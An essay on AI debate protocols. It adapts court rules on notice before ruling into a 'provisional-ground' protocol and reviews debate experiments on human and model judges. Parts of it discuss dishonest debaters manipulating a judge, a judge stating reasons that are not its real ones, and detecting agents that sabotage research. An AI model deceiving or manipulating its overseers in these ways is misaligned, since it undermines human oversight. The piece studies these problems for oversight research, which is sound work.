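The 2019 rules are looser, which helps here, because the judge has to decide whether the claim is more accurate *and helpful* with the objection attached. If Alice says that the patch stops the crash, Bob can object that it also writes names to a log that contractors can read. Alice would probably concede this and win the argument about the crash, but the company could still see the exposure in the record. Under the rules of doubly-efficient debate, Bob couldn't raise the objection, because he can only name a step that Alice has carried out wrongly.

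## Rules that announce the ground of decision before the verdict

In the United States, Germany and France, a judge may often decide a case on a point that neither side raised, as long as the judge tells both sides about it and lets them answer before ruling.

### Notice before the ruling

Patrick Day, a Florida prisoner serving 55 years for murder, asked a federal court to review his conviction. He had one year to file, not counting the time Florida's courts spent on his challenge there. Florida calculated that he had used 352 days and conceded that his petition was on time. A magistrate judge checked the papers and counted 388. The judge ordered Day to explain why the court should not dismiss his petition as late, found his answers inadequate and recommended dismissal.

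In *Day v. McDonough* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold the dismissal of a Florida prisoner's petition that was filed too late, although the state had miscalculated the time and called it timely. Justice Ginsburg wrote that no law makes a judge who spots such an error "suppress that knowledge". Before dismissing the petition, however, the judge must give the parties "fair notice and an opportunity to present their positions", make sure that the delay in raising the issue has not significantly harmed the prisoner, and consider whether it would be more just to decide the petition on its merits. If Florida had deliberately waived the time limit, the judge could not have enforced it.

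Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought the judge should have pointed out the mistake to Florida and invited it to amend its answer. The arithmetic would be the same, but a party would make the argument instead of the judge. This approach has some merit in AI debate, because a debater who takes up the judge's point has a reason to prove it, and the judge can go back to weighing the arguments.

In *Race v. Salmonsen* (2025), the Ninth Circuit reviewed a trial court that had dismissed a prisoner's petition on its own initiative without giving him notice. The trial court reasoned that a memorandum he filed with the petition showed that he knew his rights. The Ninth Circuit held that his apparent awareness did not replace formal notice from the court, which is closer to the majority's view in *Lankford* than to the dissent's. A debater who mentions the contractors' log in passing is in a similar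 position, since it knows about the log but not that the verdict may depend on it.

In civil cases, a federal court can grant *summary judgment*, which ends a case without a trial when the important facts are not really in dispute. Usually one party asks for it. Rule 56(f) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also lets the court rule for the party that did not ask, rely on grounds that nobody raised, or consider summary judgment unprompted. The court must first give the parties notice and a reasonable time to respond and, if it is acting unprompted, identify the facts that may not be in dispute. Rule 56(f) sets no penalty for skipping the notice, so the losing party has to appeal.

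The notice does not need to contain much. In a case that later reached the Tenth Circuit (2017), the trial court told a litigant named Homer on 11 July 2014 that it might rule for the government because of a time limit, and gave him until 1 August to respond.

### What happens when notice is missing

California gives the parties a stronger remedy on appeal. Under section 68081 of the *California Code, Government Code* (FindLaw), an appeals court must let the parties file extra briefs before it decides a case on an issue that none of them proposed or briefed. If it doesn't, any party that asks in time is entitled to a rehearing.

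Whether section 68081 entitles a party to a rehearing depends partly on what counts as an issue. The California Courts of Appeal (2003) refused one even though the court had used a legal theory that Columbia Cascade, one of the parties, had not offered. Shatz (2025), in *Come again?*, argues that deciding cases on surprise legal theories violates due process and that section 68081 exists to prevent it. Any AI protocol modelled on the section would need its own rule for distinguishing a new issue from new reasoning about an old one.

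A court can also reopen a case before ruling on it. *Supplemental briefing ordered in Coastal Commission, taxpayer standing cases* (Ettinger, 2025) reports that California's Supreme Court heard argument on 3 December 2025 in a dispute between a developer and the state's Coastal Commission. A week later, the court reopened the case and ordered briefs on specific questions, including whether the Commission had properly taken jurisdiction over the developer's permit.

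German law requires notice in a wider range of situations. Section 139 of the German Code of Civil Procedure (English translation published by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection) covers points that a party has recognisably overlooked or thought insignificant. The court may base its decision on such a point only after drawing attention to it and allowing a response. The same applies if the court assesses a point differently from both parties, even if they have argued about it at length. Points that concern only an ancillary claim are exempt.

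The court has to give this notice as early as possible and put it in writing. The file is the only accepted proof that the court gave notice, and it can be challenged only by proving forgery. If a party cannot answer at once, it can ask for time to reply in writing. If the court notices before judgment that it has broken these rules in a way that matters to the decision, section 156 requires it to reopen the hearing. Gesetze im Internet's *German Code of Civil Procedure* also lists a section on redress when a court has violated a party's right to a fair hearing. The translation of these sections follows the law as amended in October 2013, so the current German text may differ.

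In France, article 16 of the Code of Civil Procedure forbids judges to base a decision on a legal ground they raised themselves without first inviting the parties to comment. The Cour de cassation (2024), the country's highest civil court, restated this rule and a related one, that judges may rely on the parties' own arguments and documents only if the parties have had a chance to debate them. French Business Law's *Article 16* gives an unofficial English version.

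The usual remedy is for the higher court to quash the judgment. *La perte de chance et le principe du contradictoire* (2016) discusses a case in which the Paris court of appeal relied on "loss of chance", the idea that someone can be compensated for losing a possible benefit. Neither party had raised it, and the Cour de cassation quashed the decision. Parties arguing over whether the full loss is recoverable have little reason to argue whether the lost chance was 20% or 60%.

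The Cour de cassation (2025) applied the same rule to a missed deadline. An appeal court had declared a case lapsed because one party did not serve papers on the others in time, and it had not invited observations on that ground. The Cour de cassation (2024), ruling on an oral hearing, refused to presume that the parties had debated a point the judge had raised independently when one of them was absent. The rule has exceptions, and the Cour de cassation (2014) allowed an appeal court to raise the lateness of an appeal without inviting observations.

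Under French Business Law's *Article 1015*, the Cour de cassation must tell the parties before it upholds a judgment by replacing an incorrect reason with a correct legal one. This lets the losing party answer the new reason, even though the substitution would not change the outcome.

### A provisional-ground protocol

The following protocol for AI debate is a construction from these legal rules. Nobody seems to have tested it.

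1. Before the debate, the developer writes down the question, the verdicts the judge may give, the standard it must apply and how the result will be used. The judge and both debaters receive the same text.
2. The debaters argue. Either can add an issue to the record, as long as the other has a turn to answer it.
3. The judge states a *provisional ground*: the verdict it would give now, the findings on which that verdict rests and the evidence for them.
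4. Each debater replies to the provisional ground, with new evidence if it has any, and then answers the other's reply.
5. The judge gives a verdict based only on issues in the record, which now include the provisional ground.
6. If the judge wants to rely on something else, even for the same verdict, it states a new provisional ground and the debaters reply again.

The named ground and time to reply come from Rule 56(f), and the written record comes from section 139. The last step combines California's rehearing with the French rule about replacing a reason.

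One can treat a ground as new if an honest debater who knew only about the old ground would have had no reason to look for the evidence that now matters. For example, if the judge's first concern is that the log contains customers' names, a later concern about their email addresses in the same log has the same ground, but a concern that the log will fill the server's disk has a new one.

In the patch example, the company records the question "Does the patch fix the bug?" The judge may accept the patch, reject it, or accept it on the condition that the agent deletes the logging line. The judge has to decide which side is more likely to be right. If the patch is accepted, the company will use it in its live invoicing system.

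The debaters argue about the bug. The judge decides that the patch fixes it, but notices the log and announces that it will reject the patch because outside contractors could read customers' names in it. The defending debater points to a later line that removes the names before anything reaches the log. The attacking debater runs the export and confirms that this works. The judge can now accept the patch because it fixes the bug. Both sides have already argued about that, so the judge doesn't need to reopen the debate.

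If the attacker instead finds that the line doesn't run when the export retries after a failure, the judge can reject the patch on the ground it announced, or accept it on condition that the agent deletes the logging line.

If nobody notices the log, the judge announces that it will accept the patch because it fixes the bug. The attacker still learns that it has probably lost the argument about the bug, so it has a reason to look for another fault while it has a turn left. It may look at the log, but the protocol can't guarantee that.

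The provisional ground is for requirements that nobody thought to list at the start but that the judge identifies when it sees the patch.

### Hanson's policy debates

In 2026, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar exchange in *LLM-judged policy debates*. He thinks the conventional wisdom on many policies conflicts with details that experts know, and that experts who say so face accusations of political bias. Language models usually repeat the conventional wisdom but can also state many of the details. They don't identify the conflict until someone points it out.

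His draft process starts with a policy claim, two debaters and a language model as the judge. All three publish an initial position of up to about 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. In each of the next two rounds, both debaters submit an analysis of up to about 2,000 words that cites expert sources, and the judge then publishes its own analysis and a revised position. After a third pair of submissions from the debaters, the judge gives its final analysis and verdict.

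The debaters therefore know the judge's starting position and see its reasoning twice while they can still respond. Hanson also suggests that the participants could agree on a framework beforehand, such as economic efficiency, and train the judge to use it. The debaters would then know part of the standard and wouldn't have to argue about questions such as whether efficiency matters more than equality.

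Hanson's process allows the judge to decide on grounds the judge hasn't published. In a debate about rent control, the judge could discuss housing supply in both interim analyses and then decide on the cost of enforcement, which neither debater had addressed. Step 6 would require another round of replies. His process better reveals gradual changes in the judge's view, because the judge publishes a position at every stage. It also requires a full exchange every time, with up to 12,000 words from the debaters.

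### Replies tailored to the judge

One reader of Hanson's post objected that language models are so easy to manipulate that the debates would become a game of "magic phrases". Kenton and colleagues likewise warn that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task. A debater who knows what worries the judge can write whatever will remove that worry, whether or not it is true.

Whether replies do more good than harm depends on how often the judge's provisional ground is mistaken. Suppose that 30 of 100 patches leak data, and the judge suspects 24 of these along with 14 safe patches. If it rejects every patch it suspects, it makes 20 mistakes, rejecting 14 safe patches and accepting 6 leaking ones. If replies clear 90% of the suspected safe patches but also 10% of the suspected leaking ones, the judge makes 9.8 mistakes on average.

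More generally, let *r* be the share of false suspicions that the defender dispels, and *s* the share of true ones. Replies reduce the number of mistakes when 14*r* > 24*s*, that is, when *s* is less than about 58% of *r*. If accepting a leaking patch is ten times as bad as rejecting a safe one, *s* has to be less than about 6% of *r*. The replies in the example would then do more harm than good, even though they halve the number of mistakes.

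The judge could name the issue without revealing which way it leans. Section 139 requires a German court to point out what a party has overlooked, but not to announce who will win. Hiding the judge's leaning makes it harder for debaters to flatter its existing view, but a debater who is about to lose might not realise that it needs a new argument.

Letting the judge check the replies itself may not solve the problem either. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, two judge models failed up to 7.5 percentage points more often when they could check a few facts than when they could check none. Before giving a judge tools for checking, a developer should test whether the tools improve its verdicts.

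### Stated reasons that are not the real ones

The protocol controls which reasons the judge states, but other reasons may have produced the verdict. A model could state a concern about the log but reject the patch because of its style, whatever the defender proves about the log. The debaters would then have received notice of the wrong issue. The German requirement of a written file has the same limit, since the file can prove that the court mentioned a point but not that the point decided the case.

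Another of Hanson's readers raised the related concern that observers can't trace how a language model reaches its verdict, so nobody can refute an accusation of bias. Publishing the judge's analysis gives observers something to criticise, but doesn't remove this difficulty.

Rerunning the judge on a version of the patch that logs no personal data partly checks its stated reason. If the judge still rejects the patch, either it has a second sufficient reason, which it then has to announce too, or its stated reason was false.

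Another safeguard is to determine the verdict by a fixed rule instead of leaving it to the judge. The judge answers each recorded question separately, and the rule combines the answers. For example, the rule might accept a patch only if the judge finds that it fixes the bug and exposes no data. An objection to the patch's style then can't directly affect the verdict.

The judge's dislike of the style could still affect the verdict indirectly, by making the judge more willing to believe that the patch leaks. But the judge would then have to make a false finding about data exposure, an issue the defender knew about in advance and could dispute. That seems better than a hidden reason that nobody can answer. Notice helps less if the judge ignores the defender's evidence.

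### When to stop

Every reply can draw the judge's attention to something new. If any new point reopened the debate, a losing debater could prolong the debate as long as it could think of objections. Under the protocol, the debate reopens only if the judge intends to rely on a new ground, so a debater gains nothing from an objection that the judge considers unimportant.

The judge can also skip replies that would add little, ruling at once if both debaters have already argued about the provisional ground, including the findings the judge means to rely on. If the ground is new in one debate in ten, and a round of replies costs half as much as the original debate, the replies add 5% to the average cost. The judge still has to write a provisional ground every time, which may be expensive in a large training run. Courts face the same trade-off. The first rule in the House Judiciary Committee's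 *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2022) sets the aim of a "just, speedy, and inexpensive" outcome.

A simple stopping rule lets the judge replace its provisional ground at most twice. If it would then rely on another new ground, it gives no verdict, records what it noticed and passes the case to a person. If each round of replies had a one-in-five chance of leading to a new ground, about one debate in 125 would end this way.

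If the judge notices a leak late, giving no verdict is better than making the judge ignore the leak. Giving no verdict also fits *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, where the judge is meant to reach a confident verdict only after receiving a fully satisfactory reason.

The stopping rule prevents some correct verdicts, because the judge's last ground may be right even if nobody has had a chance to answer it. It also causes delays, which can favour one side. For example, if the company won't use a patch without a verdict, the attacker gets what it wanted whenever the judge fails to decide.

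The developer also has to choose a training reward for debates that end without a verdict. If the developer leaves them out, the debaters learn less about unusual issues, which are probably the ones that cause repeated reopening. If both sides receive half the reward for winning, a debater who expects to do worse than that has a reason to distract the judge with new issues. Giving both sides the reward for losing removes this incentive, but it penalises an honest debater because the judge could not settle on a ground.

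## What the experiments show

No published experiment seems to vary whether debaters know the deciding question while holding the cases and the judge fixed, but the field is growing quickly and a small comparison in an appendix would be easy to miss. Some experiments have varied something close to disclosure, such as whether the judge can ask questions, whether the judge answers the question that the debaters argued, or when an opponent has to name its answer.

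### Knowing which answer to rule out

Irving and colleagues ran the first debate experiment in 2018 with pictures of handwritten digits. Their judge was an image classifier trained to recognise a digit from a few random pixels. Two debaters could see the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels, one to support the right digit and the other to support a wrong one. The judge saw only those pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four. When the debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9% with six and 85.2% with four.

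"AI safety via debate" tested this with and without making the debaters commit to a digit at the start. The honest debater did better when the dishonest one had to commit, as one would expect, because without commitment the dishonest debater could wait and choose whichever wrong digit best fit the revealed pixels. Suppose the picture shows a 7. If the dishonest debater has committed to 1, the honest debater can reveal pixels from the bar across the top, which a 1 lacks. If the dishonest debater has not committed, those pixels may rule out 1 but still allow it to claim 9.

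With commitment, the honest debater therefore learns which comparison will decide the verdict, much as it would with disclosure. But commitment also takes options away from the dishonest debater, so the experiment can't show how much the information alone helped the honest one.

A more thorough version of the image experiment appeared in 2026. The judge sees four of a picture's 36 cells. A first agent names a class, such as the digit 7, and a second agent tries to undermine it, with each choosing two of the cells. Under one rule, the second agent names a rival class before anyone reveals a cell. Under another, it names the rival after all four are visible. The results for handwritten digits, with judges that saw only the cells, were:

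| When the second agent names its class | How the agents choose cells | First agent names the right digit | Judge picks the right digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cells | Two at a time | 93.8% | 58.4% |
| After the cells | Two at a time | 88.1% | 87.8% |
| Before the cells | One at a time | 88.6% | 58.6% |
| After the cells | One at a time | 84.6% | 81.4% |

The first agent's answers were four to six percentage points better when it knew early which rival it faced. However, early disclosure also lets the second agent name the same digit as the first, and then neither gains anything from the choice of cells. The cells the judge saw under early disclosure were about as informative as random ones. The comparison mixes the effect of knowing the rival with this loss of incentive, so it is weak evidence for disclosure.

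The same experiment gives better evidence about another kind of knowledge, because its agents could calculate exactly how the judge would respond to any set of cells. The experimenters first used a judge that they had trained on random cells and then left unchanged. As a lone consultant searched harder for cells that would persuade this judge, accuracy fell on all six sets of pictures, by 3.1% to 22.8%. With an opponent, accuracy stayed roughly level. But debate was never more than 2.9% more accurate than a consultant that could not search, so the opponent seems mainly to have stopped the first agent from exploiting the judge.

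When the experimenters instead trained the judge on the evidence each protocol produced, debate and consultancy worked about equally well. Some of these judges could also see the class the first agent claimed, and the best policy they learned was mostly to accept it.

### Showing debaters the judge's doubts

Michael and colleagues (2023) used people as debaters and judges. The debaters had read a story and argued over a question about it, and the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Everyone knew the question and both answers, and the debaters could also see the judge's current probabilities. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The team traced 46% of the errors in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, and 52% of the errors in consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

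Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Model judges reached 76% accuracy, compared with 48% without help, and human judges reached 88%, compared with 60%. Both experiments show that debaters can bring hidden facts to a judge when they know the question the judge must decide, but neither included debaters who didn't know it.

Khan and colleagues also let judges ask questions between rounds. A judge who asks "Why did the captain turn back?" partly discloses its thinking to both debaters while they can still respond. The questions made no significant difference to accuracy. Elasky and colleagues later found the same in preliminary trials with a newer model and dropped the questions from their main experiments.

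These null results count somewhat against the idea that revealing a judge's concerns improves verdicts. They are weaker evidence than they seem, because the debaters already knew the question and the two possible answers. A judge's query could therefore only narrow an issue they already knew about, not correct a debater who was arguing about the wrong thing.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the experimenters assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer at random. Debate also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. In their *open debate*, one debater chose which answer to defend and the other had to argue the opposite side. When the chosen answer was wrong, judges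 accepted it less often than in open consultancy, where nobody argued against it. Both debaters knew the question, which stayed the same whichever answer the first debater chose.

Debaters also respond to information about the judge's opinions. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models chose sides on subjective questions. They very rarely argued against their prior beliefs when they knew nothing particular about the judge, but they tended to take the judge's side when given a description of a judge who disagreed with them. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment could not measure whether this made verdicts better or worse. It does show that describing the judge can change what a debater argues, so a developer who discloses the decisive question should try not to disclose the answer the judge prefers.

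### Checking a fact after the debate

In the experiment on limited verification, a few fact-checks made judges worse. Unusually, the judge consulted its source after the debate had finished, so the debaters could not see what it was checking or respond to the result.

The debates were about three fictional continents, each with a page-long description that the debaters had but the judge did not. There were 318 debates for each judge model, three on each of 106 questions. After reading a transcript, the judge could ask another model whether the description supported a particular assertion, and that model could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

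| Checks allowed | Larger judge fooled by the dishonest debater | Smaller judge fooled by the dishonest debater |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Some judgments that were correct without checks became wrong when checks were added. For the larger judge, about 60% of these reversals happened because the checking model rejected a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The checking model answered "no", although the description stated that the government had paid and mentioned no dispute. The honest debater could have cleared this up in a sentence. For the smaller judge, about 80% of the reversals involved a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and an opponent could have pointed out that it was irrelevant.

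These are the sort of mistakes one would expect from a judge that relies on something new after the debaters have stopped arguing. No version of the experiment included a reply, so it is unknown whether one would have corrected them. A more accurate checking model might also have prevented many of the larger judge's errors without a reply.

### Answering a question nobody argued

Carro and colleagues came closest to testing an undisclosed question, although they were studying whether a debate that corrects one false belief also corrects related ones.

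The experiment used 100 pairs of opposing statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Each pair depended on a more general claim. For example, a debate might concern whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded exploratory research. The general claim in that case is that supersonic aircraft exist. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

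Human participants picked a statement, read the debate and then picked again. In the ordinary version, both choices concerned the statements the debaters had argued about. In the other version, participants read the same kind of debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The debaters' prompts did not mention this question.

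| What participants judged at the end | Participants | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question that the debaters argued | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A related question that they did not argue | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| The question that a lone consultant argued | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Participants ended up about equally accurate whether or not the debaters had argued about the question, though the improvement was statistically significant only when they had. The difference between the two debate groups is very uncertain, with a 95% interval running from 15 points in favour of the group whose debaters hadn't argued about the question to 13 points in favour of the other. With about 90 people in each group, this comparison would reliably detect only a difference of around 20 points, so the similar accuracy doesn't show that disclosure makes no difference.

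The design also makes the undisclosed question unusually easy. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue consistently from its general claim, so a debater who defended the 1970s ban had to maintain that supersonic aircraft existed. A reader convinced of that can work out the likely answer about the accident. The improvement on the unargued question came from people who had started with the false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 31% to 48%, while accuracy among the rest fell slightly.

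In the software patch example, by contrast, proving that the patch fixes the bug provides no information about whether the log exposes personal data. So the experiment suggests that debaters can sometimes inform a verdict on a question they don't know about, if it depends on the same fact as the question they argue. It provides little evidence about questions that depend on other facts.

A lone consultant raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100 without making them more accurate. The judges could question the consultant. Knowing a judge's doubts may help a consultant remove them, whether or not they are justified, but the experiment had no consultancy sessions without questions for comparison.

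AI judges did less well than people. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% accuracy after reading debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite significant. Three small open models also became less accurate, but the drop was significant for only one of them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already.

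When Claude Sonnet 4, the judge, was told to start from an assigned belief, its accuracy stayed close to 50% on both the argued and unargued questions. A test of disclosure with this judge would find no effect, even if disclosure greatly improved the debaters' arguments.

### From a raised flaw to a correct verdict

The case for disclosure assumes that a judge reaches better verdicts after a debater raises the relevant flaw. Elasky and colleagues ran the most direct test of this assumption, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The critic was a second copy of the model that had proposed the solution, and the judge was a weaker model. All three had the problem, the proposed solution, and the question to be decided, which was whether the solution was correct.

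The team compared debate with a form of consultancy in which the proposer defended its own solution, using 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles. It measured the judge's performance with *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions. For correct solutions, F1 is 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), using the same counts as the Matthews correlation coefficient. F1 for wrong solutions uses the same formula with the roles of correct and wrong reversed. The judge in the earlier example, which accepts all 75 correct answers and 20 of the 25 wrong ones, has F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.33, so its macro-F1 is 0.61.

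Debate helped in three of the five pairings of models. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in cases where it reached the correct verdict:

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
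| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more correct ones. The critic in each of these pairings was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, whereas in the other two it was about as good as the judge. Having only five pairings makes it hard to separate the effects of the critic's advantage, the judge's checking and the models' general ability. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the first gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

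*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a write-up of the same experiments by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a program meant to build a tree (a network that branches out from a root) with *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The size of a point's subtree is the number of points at or below it. The program rejected a request only when *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. With three points, it is 5, because the root's subtree has size 3 and the other two have size 1 each. A judge without a critic tried the supplied examples and a trivial case, and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave an input that the program handled wrongly. The judge checked that input and changed its verdict.

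The first judge had run some tests, but none that could expose the flaw. A judge could likewise miss a patch's data exposure if nobody mentions it, even after testing the patch carefully for other faults.

In one example from an unsuccessful pairing, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks that listed a special case for 0, which the code did not contain, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. Telling debaters the decisive question would not help here, since the critic had already found and explained the flaw.

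Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the solution and the critic's first statement agreed with judges who read the full debate on 94–99% of verdicts. This is a reason to doubt that replies are worth including in ordinary cases. It doesn't show whether replies help when the judge raises a new issue, because everyone in these debates knew the issue from the start.

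The team also found a mismatch between the debaters' arguments and the judge's verdict in early trials on mathematics. It told the judge to consider only the final answer, but models often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning, so a critic could refute a step without showing that the answer was wrong. The debaters knew the question the judge had to decide, but the easiest objections to find did not address it. The training experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had the same mismatch.

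A research note on detecting AI agents that sabotage research projects gives a faint hint that a narrower question helps. Debate gave little or no improvement over a judge working alone. Investigations with a narrow scope raised the AUROC by about 0.09, a difference within the noise. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen sabotaged project than to a randomly chosen honest one, so the judge ranked about nine more such pairs correctly out of every hundred. A narrow scope tells investigators what to look for, which resembles disclosure, but it also gives them less to examine.

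### An experiment that would isolate disclosure

A direct test would keep the cases, the models and the judge's instructions fixed and change only what the debaters know about the decisive question. Software patches would suit this test because the experimenter can plant flaws and so knows the right verdict.

Suppose there are 600 patches, each meant to fix a bug. Half of the 600 leave the bug in place, and half expose personal data. The experimenter plants the two flaws independently, so 150 patches have both flaws, 150 have neither, 150 only leave the bug in place and 150 only expose personal data. In every debate, one side argues for accepting the patch and the other for rejecting it. The judge is told to reject a patch if and only if it exposes personal data.

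The debaters' prompts would differ in one sentence:

- **True question.** The judge will decide whether the patch exposes personal data.
- **Different question.** The judge will decide whether the patch fixes the bug.
- **No question.** The judge will decide whether to accept the patch.

The experimenter should then repeat the experiment with the bug as the judge's question, so that each issue is decisive in some runs and a distraction in others. Otherwise, a positive result might only mean that models argue better about data than about bugs.

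The first measurement is how often the attacking debater raises the planted flaw. To count, the debater has to identify the line that exposes the data, not just give a general warning about privacy. Whoever marks the transcripts should not know which prompt the debaters had. The second measurement is how often the verdict is right, with separate figures for flawed and sound patches, because a judge who rejects more of both after hearing about data exposure would catch more leaks without being any more accurate.

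Measuring both would show where disclosure succeeds or fails:

| Debaters who know the true question raise the flaw... | Verdicts are... | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More often | More accurate | Disclosure helps through better objections |
| More often | No more accurate | The judge ignores the objections, or would have found the flaws alone |
| No more often | More accurate | Better defences, or fewer distracting arguments |
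| No more often | No more accurate | The debaters guess the issue anyway, or can't find the flaw |

Some of the sound patches should look suspicious, like the earlier one that strips out customers' names before anything reaches the log, to test whether disclosure prevents wrongful rejections. When checking the results, the experimenter should also include false but plausible defences of leaking patches, since disclosure gives the defender time to prepare those too.

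The flaws should vary in how easy they are to guess, from a password printed in a log to a log that is a problem only because a separate document gives outside contractors access to it. All the debaters should receive that document. If the argument about guessing is right, disclosure will make more difference for flaws that are harder to guess.

The judge would first need to be tested without debaters. If it already finds nearly every leak, debaters can add little, and if it can't recognise a leak that someone points out, better objections won't help. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest testing several pairings of models and recording whether the judge checks what the critic says.

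The experimenter would need about 290 separate cases for each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct verdicts from 70% to 80%. Testing all three prompts on the same 600 patches should therefore be enough to detect an effect of that size, though perhaps not for each kind of flaw separately.

Because the flaws are independent, they would also show whether the judge follows its instructions. A judge told to decide only on data exposure should reject patches that expose no data equally often, whether or not they have the bug. If debaters who think the case is about the bug lead the judge to reject more patches that still have it, they have changed the question the judge is answering, as well as failing to address the original one.

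The first version should use debaters that haven't been trained on the judge's verdicts, because such training could reveal the hidden question. A later version could train them and measure how many verdicts they need before debaters given the wrong question begin to raise the right flaws. That version could also disclose the question only after the opening arguments, to test whether a late chance to reply works as well as knowing the question from the start.
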